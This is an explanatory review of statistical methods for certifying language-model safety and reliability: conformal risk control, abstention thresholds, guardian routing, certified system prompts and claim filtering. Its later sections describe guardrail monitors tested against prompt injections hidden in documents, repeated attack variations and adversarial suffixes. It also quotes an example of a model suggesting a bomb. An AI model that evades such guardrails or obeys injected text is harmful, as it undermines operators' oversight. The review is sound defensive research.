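The loss in each case is the share of the correct answer that the model misses, such as the share of polyp pixels left outside the outline. A model can reach zero loss by marking every pixel or listing every emotion, just as a chatbot can be safe by refusing every request, but neither would be useful. The threshold therefore serves a similar purpose here, although the harm is an omission rather than something the model wrote.

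For each repeat, the researchers drew 200 calibration cases and 500 test cases. They set a limit of 0.4 on CVaR_0.8, with δ = 0.10, and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. *Coverage* here means the share of repeats in which the risk on the test cases stayed within the limit, and it should be at least 0.90. (In selective classification, the same word means the share of prompts answered.)

| Method | Polyp outlines | Objects in photographs | Emotions in comments |
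|---|---|---|---|
| L-statistic | 0.844 | 0.841 | 0.844 |
| Occupancy | 0.935 | 0.959 | 0.925 |
| Berk-Jones, adapted to the tail | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The Berk-Jones version never failed, but it was far too cautious. It listed an average of 11.1 emotions per Reddit comment, too many for a reader to learn much about the comment's mood. The occupancy method listed an average of 5.4.

At first sight the L-statistic method failed all three tests, and Shi and colleagues conclude that it lacks valid risk control when the calibration set is small. Most of the shortfall, however, comes from how they measured coverage. The L-statistic bound is meant to cover the risk over all future cases, whereas the test asks whether the risk in one batch of 500 stayed within the limit. The batch adds sampling error of its own. A bound with exactly 90 per cent confidence for the long-run risk would cover the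 batch risk only about 86 per cent of the time, because

Φ(1.28 × √(500/700)) ≈ 0.86,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 1.28 is its 90 per cent quantile. The observed figures are about two percentage points below that. To cover the next 500 cases with 90 per cent confidence, an operator would need a margin about 18 per cent wider. The occupancy bound already allows for the size of the batch, so the comparison favours it.

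Another possible cause is the variance sum in the paper's description of the L-statistic baseline, which omits the ratings, but the results suggest that the code did not use it. That sum would give a margin of about 0.022 on every task, however widely the losses varied. Coverage would then drop to about 58 per cent if the losses were all or nothing, and could be well above 90 per cent if they were tightly bunched, so three such different tasks would be unlikely to give 0.844, 0.841 and 0.844. A margin that adjusts to the spread of the losses would be expected to give nearly equal figures just under 0.86. The observed figures are nearly equal but about two points lower, probably because of the normal approximation with only 200 cases.

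The L-statistic therefore did better than the headline figures suggest, but these tests were not especially hard for it. The approximation is weakest when harm is rare, as it might be for a well-behaved chatbot. In these tasks, a CVaR_0.8 of 0.4 means that substantial losses were common.

The occupancy method met its stated confidence level on every task. It also did so for a second risk measure, the average loss between the 85th and 95th percentiles, with coverage from 0.904 to 0.937. These results are encouraging given the gaps in the method's proof, but tests on three datasets can't make up for those gaps.

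Shi and colleagues attribute the excess coverage to their loss, which changes in jumps. On 5,000 synthetic cases with a smoothly varying loss, coverage approached the stated level as the calibration set grew. They also tested a version with no δ, which limits only the average risk over many calibrations. With a limit of 0.1 on CVaR, the average was between 0.077 and 0.088 on the three tasks.

### The missing test with people

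Chen and colleagues presented their method at a major machine-learning conference in July 2025. Since then, nobody appears to have published a replication that used human raters or a language model released in 2025 or 2026.

The closest later test is by the same four researchers (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026). Their paper, *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, is mainly about a new version of the method for changing conditions. They tested Llama 3.2 3B, again using Detoxify scores in place of human ratings. As a baseline, they fixed an L-statistic threshold using 1,000 samples, and it kept the tail risk so far below the limit that they call it "severely overly conservative". The same bound was the least cautious of three in the first experiment, so this result is a reason not to expect that experiment's close fit everywhere.

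In *MultiRisk*, Joshi, Sun and colleagues (2025) calibrated several thresholds at once on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset for training models to be safe and helpful. They kept each average risk close to its target but did not limit tail risks. Their scores came from a language-model judge and a perplexity filter.

A test with people could be smaller than the first experiment. The design that Shi and colleagues used takes 700 cases per repeat. With five candidates for each of 700 prompts and three raters per candidate, it would require 10,500 ratings. The researchers could redraw the split between calibration and test prompts a thousand times without collecting more ratings, although the overlapping splits would provide less evidence about other prompts than fresh samples would. The test would measure the failure rate on human ratings, including their ties and noise, and how many refusals the limit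 causes.

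## How can most of the released outputs be guaranteed to meet a human standard?

Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft 500 X-ray reports overnight. In the morning the radiologists want to know which drafts they can use, and they can't learn that from a limit on mean or tail harm. They would rather have a set in which at least 90 per cent of the drafts are good enough. *Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) shows how to pick such a set, although the 90 per cent is guaranteed only on average over many batches.

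### From a pass mark to a p-value

The operator first chooses a pass mark, c. An output meets the standard if its disutility rating r is at most c, and otherwise it fails. The method then has four steps:

1. The operator collects rated outputs and splits them at random into a training set and a calibration set of n outputs.
2. On the training set, the operator fits a small predictor, such as a logistic regression, of whether an output will fail. Its prediction serves as the machine score r_m.
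3. For each of m new outputs, the operator computes a *conformal p-value* from the calibration set.
4. The operator applies the *Benjamini-Hochberg rule*, a standard procedure from 1995 for running many tests at once, to the m p-values.

The p-value of new output j is

p_j = (1 + number of calibration outputs that fail and have r_m ≤ r_m,j) / (n + 1).

It is small when hardly any of the known failures looked as safe as the new output. (Gui and colleagues use a score where higher is better, which only reverses the inequality.)

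For any t, the probability that output j fails and has a p-value p_j ≤ t is at most t. Suppose output j is pooled with the n calibration outputs and all the failures are ranked by machine score. If output j fails, p_j is its rank among the failures divided by n + 1. At most t(n + 1) outputs can rank low enough to give p_j ≤ t, and under exchangeability output j is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so the probability that it is one of those low-ranked failures is at most t.

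The denominator counts every calibration output, not only the failures, so the p-values are all low when the model seldom fails. For example, if 5 of 99 calibration outputs failed, no p-value can exceed 0.06.

### Choosing from a batch

The Benjamini-Hochberg rule sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk/m, and releases the first k outputs. With 99 calibration outputs, four new outputs and α = 0.10, it works like this:

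| New output | Calibration failures scoring as low | p-value | Cutoff αk/m | Released? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.025 | Yes |
| 2 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.050 | Yes |
| 3 | 5 | 0.06 | 0.075 | Yes |
| 4 | 39 | 0.40 | 0.100 | No |

The cutoffs come from an estimate of the share of released outputs that fail. Judging by the p-value at the third output's score, about 6 per cent of all outputs both fail and score that low. The expected number of such failures among four new outputs is therefore 0.24, which is 8 per cent of the three released and under the limit. Releasing all four would raise the estimate to 40 per cent.

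The result is still a threshold on the machine score, but the threshold depends on the batch as well as the calibration set. If outputs 1 and 2 each had a p-value of 0.30, output 3 would have the smallest p-value in the batch. Its cutoff would then be 0.025, and the system would withhold it.

In a batch of one, the rule releases the output if its p-value is at most α. For yes/no harm, this is the conformal risk control rule, and the guarantee weakens to a limit on harm over all prompts. A chatbot that has to reply immediately therefore gains nothing from the batch method. The method suits work that can wait in a queue, such as the overnight reports.

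### An average over batches

The quantity that the method keeps at or below α is the *false discovery rate*:

FDR = E[ failures released / max(outputs released, 1) ].

The false discovery rate (FDR) is an average over batches, so it doesn't limit the share of failures in any one of them. In a batch with three released outputs, the share can be 0, 33, 67 or 100 per cent. With batches of this size, an FDR of 10 per cent could mean that three batches in every ten contain one failure each and the rest contain none, or that all three outputs fail in one batch in ten and none fail in the others.

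The false discovery rate (FDR) is an average over batches, and a batch with no releases counts as zero. If the system releases nothing from 80 per cent of batches, half of what it releases from the others can fail and the FDR is still 10 per cent. The average is also taken over calibration sets. As with conformal risk control, an operator who uses one calibration set for a year of batches may have an unlucky one, and no δ limits the chance of that.

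The guarantee applies to the released outputs as a group, not to each one individually. An output that barely passes the threshold may be much more likely to fail the human standard than one that passes easily.

The FDR can also differ from the pooled failure rate, which selective classification measures over all released outputs. Suppose one batch releases two outputs, one of which fails, and another releases 98 with no failures. Averaging the two batch rates, as the FDR does, gives 25 per cent, but only 1 per cent of the released outputs failed. Gui and colleagues chose the FDR partly because no method can control the pooled rate when every output is bad, since any output released is then a failure. The two rates are nearly equal when batches are large and similar.

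The guarantee also may not hold for a subset that an editor picks from the released outputs. If 2 of 20 released outputs fail and the editor publishes the five liveliest, those five might include both failures, for a failure rate of 40 per cent. By contrast, the guarantee in the method of Chen and colleagues covers any choice from the kept candidates.

The theorem requires each new output to be exchangeable with the calibration outputs even when we know the other new outputs in the batch. A batch of twenty prompts from one user's session probably fails this condition, because if nineteen of them are about explosives, the twentieth probably is too. The theorem also assumes that no two scores tie, which the operator can ensure by adding a little random noise to the scores.

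### Trivia answers and X-ray reports

Gui and colleagues tested the method on 8,000 TriviaQA questions using OPT-13B and LLaMA-2-13B-chat, open-weight Meta models from 2022 and 2023 that are far behind current ones. They counted an answer as "aligned" if it scored at least 0.3 against the reference answer on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, and no one rated the answers for disutility.

Over 500 runs per setting, each selecting from 500 new answers, the mean error stayed within the target at every level tested, from 5 to 95 per cent. *Power*, the share of good answers that the system releases, depended heavily on the model. With a 5 per cent target, it reached 0.50 for LLaMA-2 but was close to zero for OPT, which got about half the questions wrong. LLaMA-2 got at most a quarter wrong, so a power of 0.50 means the system answered roughly 40 per cent of the questions.

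A simpler method, which asks the model how likely its answer is to be right and releases the answer if the stated probability is at least 1 − α, exceeded the error target and released fewer good answers. The predictor's most useful inputs measured how similar 20 sampled answers to the same question were to one another, so the operator has to generate 19 extra answers per question.

The researchers tried reference sets of 100, 500 and 2,000 questions and concluded that a few hundred are enough. Only 30 per cent of each set went to calibration, and the rest went to tuning and fitting the predictor. This matters because a p-value can't be smaller than 1/(n + 1), so the system has to release at least a share 1/(α(n + 1)) of the batch or nothing at all. For α = 0.05 and a batch of 500:

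| Reference set | Calibration outputs | Smallest possible release, if any |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 | 323 |
| 500 | 150 | 67 |
| 2,000 | 600 | 17 |

With 100 references, every run released either nothing or about two-thirds of the answers. A 5 per cent error averaged over all these runs is a poor guide to the error in the runs that released something. Five hundred references look like a sensible minimum for a limit this strict.

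The X-ray test used chest images from the MIMIC-CXR collection and a small image-to-text model that the researchers had fine-tuned on 43,300 cases. A program called CheXbert turned each draft and the radiologist's own report into 14 yes/no labels, and the draft passed if at least 12 labels matched. Again, the error stayed within the target and 500 references were enough for useful power. The paper shows power only as curves, which lie below those for trivia. In one example, the system withheld a draft that wrongly reported an enlarged heart because its predicted chance of passing was 0.19, below the cutoff of 0.59.

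Both pass marks only approximate human judgement, and one can be too strict while the other can be too lenient. On a question about the club in the film *Cabaret*, the model's answer "Kit Kat Klub" counted as a failure against the reference answer "KitKat", although a person would accept it. An X-ray draft that missed a patient's only abnormality, even a collapsed lung, could still match 12 labels and pass. Gui and colleagues acknowledge that CheXbert and human evaluation can disagree and suggest repeating the work with human labels.

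### When a stricter limit doesn't make answers more reliable

Most chatbots have to answer each prompt as it arrives, not in batches, so other methods set one threshold in advance. *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) applies conformal risk control to factual errors. The loss is 1 if the system gives a wrong answer and 0 otherwise, so the method limits the expected number of wrong answers as a share of all prompts, not just answered ones.

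To compute their score, the model answers a question once, then ten more times with some randomness, and estimates how many of the ten match the first answer. If the estimate is too low, the system abstains. They tested this with Google's 2023 model Gemini Pro on TriviaQA and on Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when a person could have visited a place. The last column below is calculated from the two before it.

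| Dataset | Limit over all prompts | Wrong answers, share of all prompts | Abstained | Wrong answers, share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal Sequences | 10% | 8.2% | 11.7% | 9% |
| Temporal Sequences | 5% | 3.5% | 33.1% | 5% |
| TriviaQA | 20% | 14.2% | 11.5% | 16% |
| TriviaQA | 10% | 7.1% | 65.3% | 20% |

All four limits held. On the puzzles, halving the limit also nearly halved the error rate among answers. On trivia, the system met the stricter limit by refusing most questions, and the error rate among its remaining answers rose from 16 to 20 per cent. The test set had only 200 trivia questions, so that rise could be chance, but there is no sign of improvement.

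The likely cause is confident error. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that agreement can't reveal a mistake the model makes every time. They also tried using a plain count of matches, from 0 to 10, as the score. At the 10 per cent limit on trivia, with 300 or more calibration questions, that method abstained on every question. The model must have given wrong answers with the highest count on about a tenth of all questions, and a threshold can't separate answers that have the same score.

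### Fixing the answer rate first

An operator can see whether the system answered, so it is more useful to know the probability that an answer is right once the system has given it. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument and targets that probability directly. The operator chooses an answer rate q instead of an error limit. The threshold is the q-quantile of the calibration scores, with a small correction, so the system answers a new prompt with probability between q and q + 1/(n + 1). This step needs no human ratings.

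The ratings come in when the operator works out how reliable the answers are. If c of the n calibration answers are correct, and a share s of those correct answers pass the threshold, Bayes' rule gives

P(correct, given an answer) ≥ s · (c/n) / (q + 1/(n + 1)).

For example, with 999 calibration prompts, an answer rate of 50 per cent and 600 correct answers, of which 450 pass, the bound is just under 0.90. The observed rate is almost the same, since 450 of the 500 answers that pass are correct.

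A bound this close to the observed rate leaves almost no margin for sampling error. The proof treats c/n, the accuracy on the calibration set, as the model's true accuracy, but the two are equal only on average over calibration sets. An operator whose sample happened to be easy would get a bound that is too high. The answer-rate guarantee is sound, but the correctness figure is better read as an estimate. Trying many answer rates and keeping one whose bound exceeds 90 per cent biases the bound further upwards.

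The paper also introduces a better score. For each word or word fragment the model generates, the method measures how much the layers thought to store factual knowledge contribute to the model's internal state, how far they rotate it, and whether it then points in a direction typical of correct answers. A small trained model combines these measurements with the model's own confidence. With Gemma 3 4B, the score told right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.71 and 0.86 on six datasets. It beat the eight other scores tested on every dataset, by 0.16 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, but by only 0.01 on CommonsenseQA.

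On average, 75.0 per cent of answers were correct, the highest rate among the methods compared. The tests used models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the score requires access to a model's internals, so customers of a closed model can't compute it. The method also uses a lot of labelled data. Xu and colleagues used 80 per cent of each dataset to build the score and 10 per cent for calibration.

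Automatic judges decided which answers were correct, and their errors could favour the method. Two GPT models rechecked the answers that a first program had marked wrong, but nothing rechecked the ones it had marked right.

### Searching above a safe threshold

The stability-compensated method of Wang and colleagues again sets a fixed limit α on the error rate among answers. In their counterexample, *LEC* had an error rate of 20.8 per cent against a limit of 20 per cent. Their method fixes this flaw by searching only a short way above a certified safe threshold.

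How far the search can go depends on the *reserve*. This is the share of prompts answered at the safe threshold times the gap between α and the error rate there. If α is 20 per cent and the safe threshold answers half of all prompts with 4 per cent errors, the reserve is 0.5 × (0.20 − 0.04) = 0.08. Multiplying this by 2,738 calibration prompts gives a total of about 219. In the worst case, each further place in the score ranking adds a wrong answer and reduces that total by 1 − α = 0.8, so the search can go 219/0.8, or 273 places when rounded down, above the safe threshold.

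In practice, the operator has to estimate the reserve from separate rated data. With probability at least 1 − δ over those data, the error rate among answers, averaged over the final calibration sets, is at most α. This is weaker than a guarantee about the particular threshold the operator uses.

A high-probability guarantee of this kind doesn't mean that a system that passes certification is probably safe. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that is wrong 40 per cent of the time and has an uninformative score. With 20 certification prompts and a 20 per cent limit, it passes only if all 20 answers are right, which happens about once in 27,000 attempts. The guarantee holds because the system almost always abstains, but when it answers, it is still wrong 40 per cent of the time.

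They tested four Qwen models on three question-answering datasets, with a 20 per cent error limit in the main comparison. On CommonsenseQA, the safe threshold for Qwen2.5-32B answered 67.3 per cent of questions with 5.4 per cent errors. The search raised this to 77.5 per cent of questions with 7.8 per cent errors. The additional answers were wrong 23 per cent of the time, which exceeds the limit, but the safer answers kept the overall error rate well below it.

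That result is less impressive than it looks, because the model was wrong on only 16 per cent of the questions and could have answered every one within the limit. The method was cautious largely because it started at the threshold with the largest reserve. When it started instead at the most permissive threshold that passed certification, it answered 99.97 per cent of the questions. On TriviaQA, where the models were wrong much more often, the search added at most two percentage points to the share of questions answered.

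Learn then Test (2021) released more answers than the new method in 51 of 60 combinations of model, dataset and limit, and its guarantee applies with high probability to the chosen threshold itself. It still looks like the better default for an operator who wants to limit errors among released answers.

### Mild and severe failures count alike

All these tests sort outputs into pass and fail, which discards most of the information in a graded disutility rating. Suppose the pass mark is 0.2, so an output rated 0.19 counts as harmless. Two systems each release 1,000 outputs, and ten from each fail. The first system's failures are curt replies rated 0.25, while the second's are rated 1, the worst possible. Both systems have a failure rate of 1 per cent and satisfy the same guarantee, but the failures add 0.0025 to mean harm in the first and 0.01 in the second, and CVaR_0.99 is 0.25 in the first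 and 1 in the second.

Training the predictor only on pass and fail labels also doesn't teach it to rank severe failures as riskier than mild ones. When the severe failures are the subtle ones, such as implicit hate speech, they may make up most of the failures allowed among the released outputs.

The operator could run the method with a higher pass mark, say 0.8, and a stricter limit, say 0.1 per cent. This requires a large calibration set, because the smallest p-value must be at most 0.001. Even if the system releases the whole batch, the operator needs at least 999 calibration outputs, none of them a severe failure. This approach also sets no separate limit on milder failures.

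Alternatively, Learn then Test can limit mean harm among answers using the ratings as they are, with a bound that works with graded losses.

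## What can be adjusted besides the refusal threshold?

The thresholds discussed so far apply to finished outputs, and an output that fails leads to another attempt or a refusal. An operator can also pass the decision to a safer judge, change the model's instructions, or remove only the part of an answer that fails.

### Deferring to a safer judge

Conformal Arbitrage needs a set of possible replies and two scorers. A *primary* model scores each reply for helpfulness, and a *guardian*, which can be a more cautious model or a person, scores it for safety. If the reply with the highest helpfulness score leads by a large enough margin, the system releases it. Otherwise the guardian chooses from those with helpfulness scores near the top.

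The operator calibrates how large the lead must be. For a margin d, the shortlist for prompt x is

C_d(x) = all replies a with p(x, a) ≥ (highest p on the menu) − d,

where p is the primary's score. If three replies score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, a margin of 0.05 leaves only the top one, so the primary decides alone. A margin of 0.2 puts the first two on the shortlist, and the guardian picks the safer of them. The loss is the safety given up by choosing from the shortlist instead of the whole menu:

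L(d) = highest guardian score on the menu − highest guardian score on the shortlist.

A wider margin can only add replies to the shortlist, so this loss never rises with d. Overman and Bayati can therefore use the conformal risk control rule, with the direction reversed because a larger margin is more cautious. They take the smallest d for which

(L_1(d) + … + L_n(d) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

This limits only how much more harmful the released reply is than the safest candidate. If all the candidates are equally vile, the loss is zero whichever one the system releases. An operator could fix this by adding a refusal to the candidates and giving it the highest safety score.

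The loss is also measured using the guardian's scores, so the limit applies to human-rated harm only if those scores track it. The operator could compute the loss from human ratings and still let a guardian model choose, but then a wider shortlist could lead to a worse choice. The loss would therefore no longer be monotone, and the operator would need Learn then Test.

### Helpful against harmless

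Overman and Bayati tested the method on PKU-SafeRLHF, which pairs each prompt with two replies. Annotators marked which reply was more helpful and which was safer, and gave each reply a severity label from 0 to 3. The researchers kept the 3,552 prompts where the severities differed and the more helpful reply was the less safe one. GPT-4.1 scored helpfulness, with instructions to ignore safety. The guardian was a rule that picked the reply with the lower severity label, so the loss in this test did come from human labels.

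The table shows averages over 30 random splits, each with 500 prompts for calibration and 500 for testing. The last column, calculated from the others, is the share of prompts that a router choosing at random would have to send to the guardian to reach the same severity.

| Policy | Excess severity | More helpful reply chosen | Sent to guardian | Sent at random for the same severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
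| Primary alone | 0.676 | 51.9% | 0% | 0% |
| α = 0.5 | 0.482 | 44.3% | 35.6% | 29% |
| α = 0.3 | 0.245 | 32.5% | 71.7% | 64% |
| α = 0.1 | 0.080 | 21.4% | 91.8% | 88% |
| Guardian alone | 0 | 15.6% | 100% | 100% |

Every average was within its limit. The spread at α = 0.5 was wide enough that roughly a third of the splits probably exceeded it, which a guarantee on the average allows. (The paper describes the guardian's score as 0 or 1, but the results only make sense if the loss was in severity points. The rule should then add 3 instead of 1, which hardly matters with 500 prompts.)

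At equal severity, Conformal Arbitrage chose the more helpful reply at most 3.7 percentage points more often than random routing did, and it needed the guardian for more prompts. This is because the primary's lead measures confidence about helpfulness, which was a poor guide to safety. At α = 0.3, the replies the primary released alone averaged 0.87 severity points above the safer alternative, compared with 0.68 over all prompts. If the guardian is a person paid by the case, random routing would have cost less for the same severity.

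In the bottom row of the table, a guardian that always picks the safer reply picked the more helpful one for 15.6 per cent of prompts. This figure should be zero, because each prompt has two replies and the more helpful one is never the safer one. The most likely explanation is that the dataset's two safety annotations differ on which reply is safer for about one in six of these prompts. If so, "human-rated harm" depends on which question the annotators answered.

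The method did somewhat better at saving money. On TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 answered 83.3 per cent of multiple-choice questions correctly, and the much cheaper GPT-4.1 nano 55.9 per cent. When the loss of accuracy was limited to 10 percentage points, the two models together answered 76.6 per cent correctly, at about two-thirds of the cost of using GPT-4.1 alone. Random routing at the same cost would have scored 3.1 points lower. All these tests used ready-made sets of options, and Overman and Bayati note that free text would need a loss function designed for it.

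### Certifying a system prompt

A company that can't afford to check every reply may prefer to check the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that it places before each user's message. Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Risk Control*, treat each candidate prompt in the way that Learn then Test treats a candidate threshold:

1. The operator writes a list of candidate system prompts before looking at the validation data.
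2. The model answers the same validation queries under each candidate, and a loss function scores every answer.
3. For each candidate, the operator computes an upper confidence bound on the chosen risk, such as the mean, VaR or CVaR.
4. The operator keeps the candidates whose bounds are below α and deploys whichever of them is most helpful.

As in Learn then Test, the guarantee covers every candidate kept, so the helpfulness scores can come from the same validation queries. With 20 candidates and δ = 0.05, the Bonferroni correction limits each bound's failure probability to 0.0025.

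The main experiment is now mostly of historical interest. It used Flan-T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter Google model from 2022, with 20 system prompts and 3,500 queries from a dataset that Anthropic released for training helpful and harmless chatbots. Detoxify scored toxicity and a small reward model scored helpfulness. The researchers required VaR_0.925 to be at most 0.05 with δ = 0.05, so at most 7.5 per cent of queries could get an answer with a toxicity score above 0.05.

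The prompt with the highest average helpfulness exceeded the limit on test data, while the best prompt that passed certification stayed within it. Both told the model it was a helpful chatbot. The first also asked it to provide accurate information, share wisdom and be friendly, and the second asked it to spread positivity, share knowledge and be kind. When asked how to sabotage a roller coaster, the model with the first prompt suggested a bomb, and with the second it refused. It would have been hard to predict from the wording which prompt was safer, which is a good reason to test prompts instead of reasoning about them.

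This method would be expensive with human raters because each new system prompt produces new outputs to rate, whereas the same ratings work for every cutoff of a threshold. Testing 20 prompts on 3,500 queries each would produce 70,000 outputs. However, the operator doesn't have to score anything after deployment. The certificate covers the system's overall risk and cannot stop any particular bad answer.

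### Guardrails that only block or allow

Prompt selection becomes more useful when there is no score to threshold. Many companies use a general-purpose language model as a *guardrail*, which reads each request or reply and returns only "block" or "allow". The operator often can't see the probabilities behind the verdict, because Anthropic's interface doesn't provide them and OpenAI's doesn't provide them for its reasoning models. In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) therefore adjust the guardrail's system prompt.

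They limit the *missed-attack rate*, the share of malicious inputs that the guardrail allows, and try to let through as many benign inputs as possible. This rate has a different denominator from the risks discussed earlier. If 1 per cent of traffic is malicious and the guardrail misses 10 per cent of it, missed attacks are 0.1 per cent of all traffic. The rate doesn't change when attacks become more frequent, but it can change when they become more skilful.

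The simpler procedure, CPS, runs an automatic prompt optimiser on 20 resamples of the training data, producing 20 candidate prompts. It then tests each one on separate certification data, using an exact binomial bound with Bonferroni's correction. For α = δ = 0.10, even a prompt that misses nothing can pass only if the certification data include at least 51 malicious examples. Among the prompts that pass, CPS picks the one that allows the most benign inputs.

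Sometimes none of the 20 passes. The other procedure, CRISP, uses the results to write new prompts. In each of 20 rounds, a language model rewrites the best certified prompt to stop it blocking harmless cases, and rewrites the least risky uncertified prompt to catch attacks it missed.

Testing many prompts on the same data would normally invalidate the guarantee, because the search would overfit to the certification set. CRISP limits how much information about that set reaches the search. It first computes a bound from the training data and rejects the prompt if that bound is above α, without using the certification set. Otherwise, it computes the same bound on the certification set. If the training bound is higher, CRISP returns only that bound to the search. If not, it returns a rounded estimate from the certification set and deducts the disclosure from a fixed budget. The search ends when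 the budget runs out.

Jawad and colleagues tried both procedures, CRISP and CPS, in 12 prompt-injection settings, one for each combination of two guardrail models, two datasets and three limits (10, 20 and 30 per cent). A prompt injection is text that tries to override a model's instructions, often from inside a document. CRISP certified a prompt in all 12 settings and CPS in eight. Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on test data.

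The results for GPT-5.4 mini on injections hidden in documents show the trade-off:

| Guardrail prompt | Attacks missed | Benign inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | 38% | 93% |
| CRISP, α = 0.3 | 18% | 89% |
| CRISP, α = 0.2 | 14% | 85% |
| CRISP, α = 0.1 | 1% | 78% |

CPS is sometimes the better choice. With GPT-4o mini on the same dataset and a 10 per cent limit, the CRISP prompt allowed 58 per cent of benign inputs, while the CPS prompt allowed 84 per cent and also stayed within the limit. An operator could reasonably try CPS first and use CRISP only if no prompt passes. The operator would need to use separate certification data for each method or divide δ between the two.

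The guarantee covers only single attempts from the same population of attacks, but a separate test of repeated attempts gave encouraging results. Attackers could send up to 100 variations of each attack and succeeded if any one got through. The CRISP prompt for α = 0.1 missed at most 7 per cent of attacks, whereas a prompt from an ordinary optimiser missed 80 per cent after 40 variations.

### Removing claims instead of answers

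A long answer often contains one bad sentence among many good ones. Refusing the whole answer discards the good sentences, so some methods release only part of it. The idea comes from *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024), which addresses factual errors by splitting an answer into separate claims, scoring each claim's uncertainty, and deleting the claims that score too high.

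Suppose an answer contains four claims with machine scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and only the third is false. Any cutoff up to 0.5 leaves only true claims, so 0.5 is this answer's breaking point. The operator finds the breaking point of every calibration answer and sorts them from lowest to highest. With 99 answers and α = 0.10, the cutoff is the tenth-lowest breaking point, because nine answers may then contain an error. This is conformal risk control again, with a loss of 1 if any false claim survives. The loss is monotone because releasing more claims can't remove a false one.

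The probability that a new answer contains no false claims is guaranteed to be at least 1 − α, averaged over calibration sets. The operator decides who judges whether a reference supports a claim, and can choose a panel of people. An answer with all its claims removed counts as correct, just as a refusal counts as harmless.

In tests on GPT-4, the method raised the share of fully correct answers from 30 to 80 per cent for short biographies, from 78 to 93 per cent for general questions and from 75 to 95 per cent for mathematics problems. The answers kept most of their claims.

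In mathematics, though, a true statement may be useless without the step before it. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) points out that Mohri and Hashimoto require only that the reference facts support each surviving claim. A proof could therefore lose its middle steps and still pass. The 2025 paper's method accounts for which claims depend on which.

Harm is harder to attribute to individual claims than error is. Two sentences may be harmless separately and dangerous together, such as the name of a drug and the dose at which it kills. Deleting a sentence can also make an answer more harmful, for example if a classifier mistakes an overdose warning for dangerous content and removes it. A stricter cutoff could therefore raise or lower the human rating of what remains, so an operator who wants to limit that rating would need ratings of the shortened answers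 and a method such as Learn then Test.

### Rewriting an answer as the model writes it

Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, apply claim-by-claim checking to safety but replace unsafe claims instead of deleting them. Whenever the model seems to be finishing a sentence or line, a guardrail model scores the answer so far. If the "safe" score doesn't exceed every unsafe category's score by a set margin, the system returns to the end of the previous claim and regenerates the latest one. If it gets stuck, it adds random noise to the model's stored internal state to get more varied continuations.

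The operator can certify this procedure in two ways. They can fix the settings and compute an upper bound on the average risk. Or they can fix a risk limit, test many settings, and keep those that pass after correcting for the number of tests, as in Learn then Test. The proof bounds the mean risk, although the printed theorem is worded as if it bounded the risk of each output. A mean risk of 0.10 could come from one fully unsafe output in every ten.

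The tests used two collections of harmful requests, with added strings of text optimised to defeat the models' safety training. The paper names the models as Llama 3.1 8B and 13B, although Meta released no 13B version of Llama 3.1. Claim-by-claim generation had the lowest risk of the six methods compared. When the nominal limit was 0.10, its risk stayed below that limit in every setting tested. The method took about seven seconds per prompt, or under five when the system stored the guardrail's work on claims already approved. Generating ten complete answers and choosing the safest took over 40 seconds.

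These risks are calculated as one minus the guardrail's score for "safe". Since a guardrail also selects which claims to replace, the experiment can't detect harm that the guardrail misses, and a limit of 0.10 on its score could correspond to almost any level of human-rated harm. An operator could fix this by having people rate the finished answers and applying the same bounds to their ratings.

Kang and colleagues also state that, without the added noise, their procedure produces the same distribution of answers as generating whole answers until one passes, but a small example contradicts this. Suppose the model is equally likely to begin with a refusal or an offer to help, and the guardrail allows both openings. Every continuation of the refusal passes, but only one in ten continuations of the offer does. If the system regenerated whole answers, 91 per cent of the final answers would begin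 with the refusal. If it regenerates only the latest claim, 50 per cent do, because it keeps an opening offer and tries continuations until one passes. Some of these continuations will pass only because the guardrail missed a problem. The certificates don't depend on this theorem, since they use the measured risk of the procedure as it runs, but the example is a reason to let the system go back further than one claim.

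### Choosing among whole answers

Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, object that filtering claims out of an answer often leaves it incomplete or unhelpful. Using another language model to join the remaining claims can also introduce new errors. They prefer to leave answers intact and change how likely the system is to give each one.

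For each prompt, the model writes 20 answers. Another model estimates the chance that each claim in an answer is right, assuming the earlier claims are, and the answer's score is the product of these estimates. Ten claims at 0.95 each give 0.60, so a long answer needs more certain claims than a short one to reach the same score. The system discards answers that score below a cutoff, then picks at random from the remaining answers and an abstention. In the experiments, the abstention had a weight of 0.1 and each answer a weight of 0.045, so the system abstains 10 per cent of the time if all 20 answers pass, 18 per cent if ten pass, 53 per cent if two pass, and always if none pass.

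Tightening the cutoff can raise or lower the expected loss for a prompt. In one example, four answers pass, two of them are wrong, and the chance of releasing a wrong one is 0.09/0.28, or 32 per cent. If a stricter cutoff removes one of the correct answers, the chance rises to 0.09/0.235, or 38 per cent. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore replace the loss at each cutoff with the highest loss at that cutoff or any stricter one. This new loss never rises as the cutoff tightens, so the conformal risk control rule applies. For the exact guarantee to hold, the system must also generate 20 answers per prompt in deployment.

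The method resembles the candidate sets of Chen and colleagues, but it calibrates on the average kept answer instead of the worst. It needs just as many labels. The biography test used 632 calibration prompts with a total of 12,640 answers, which GPT-5.4 checked against Wikipedia.

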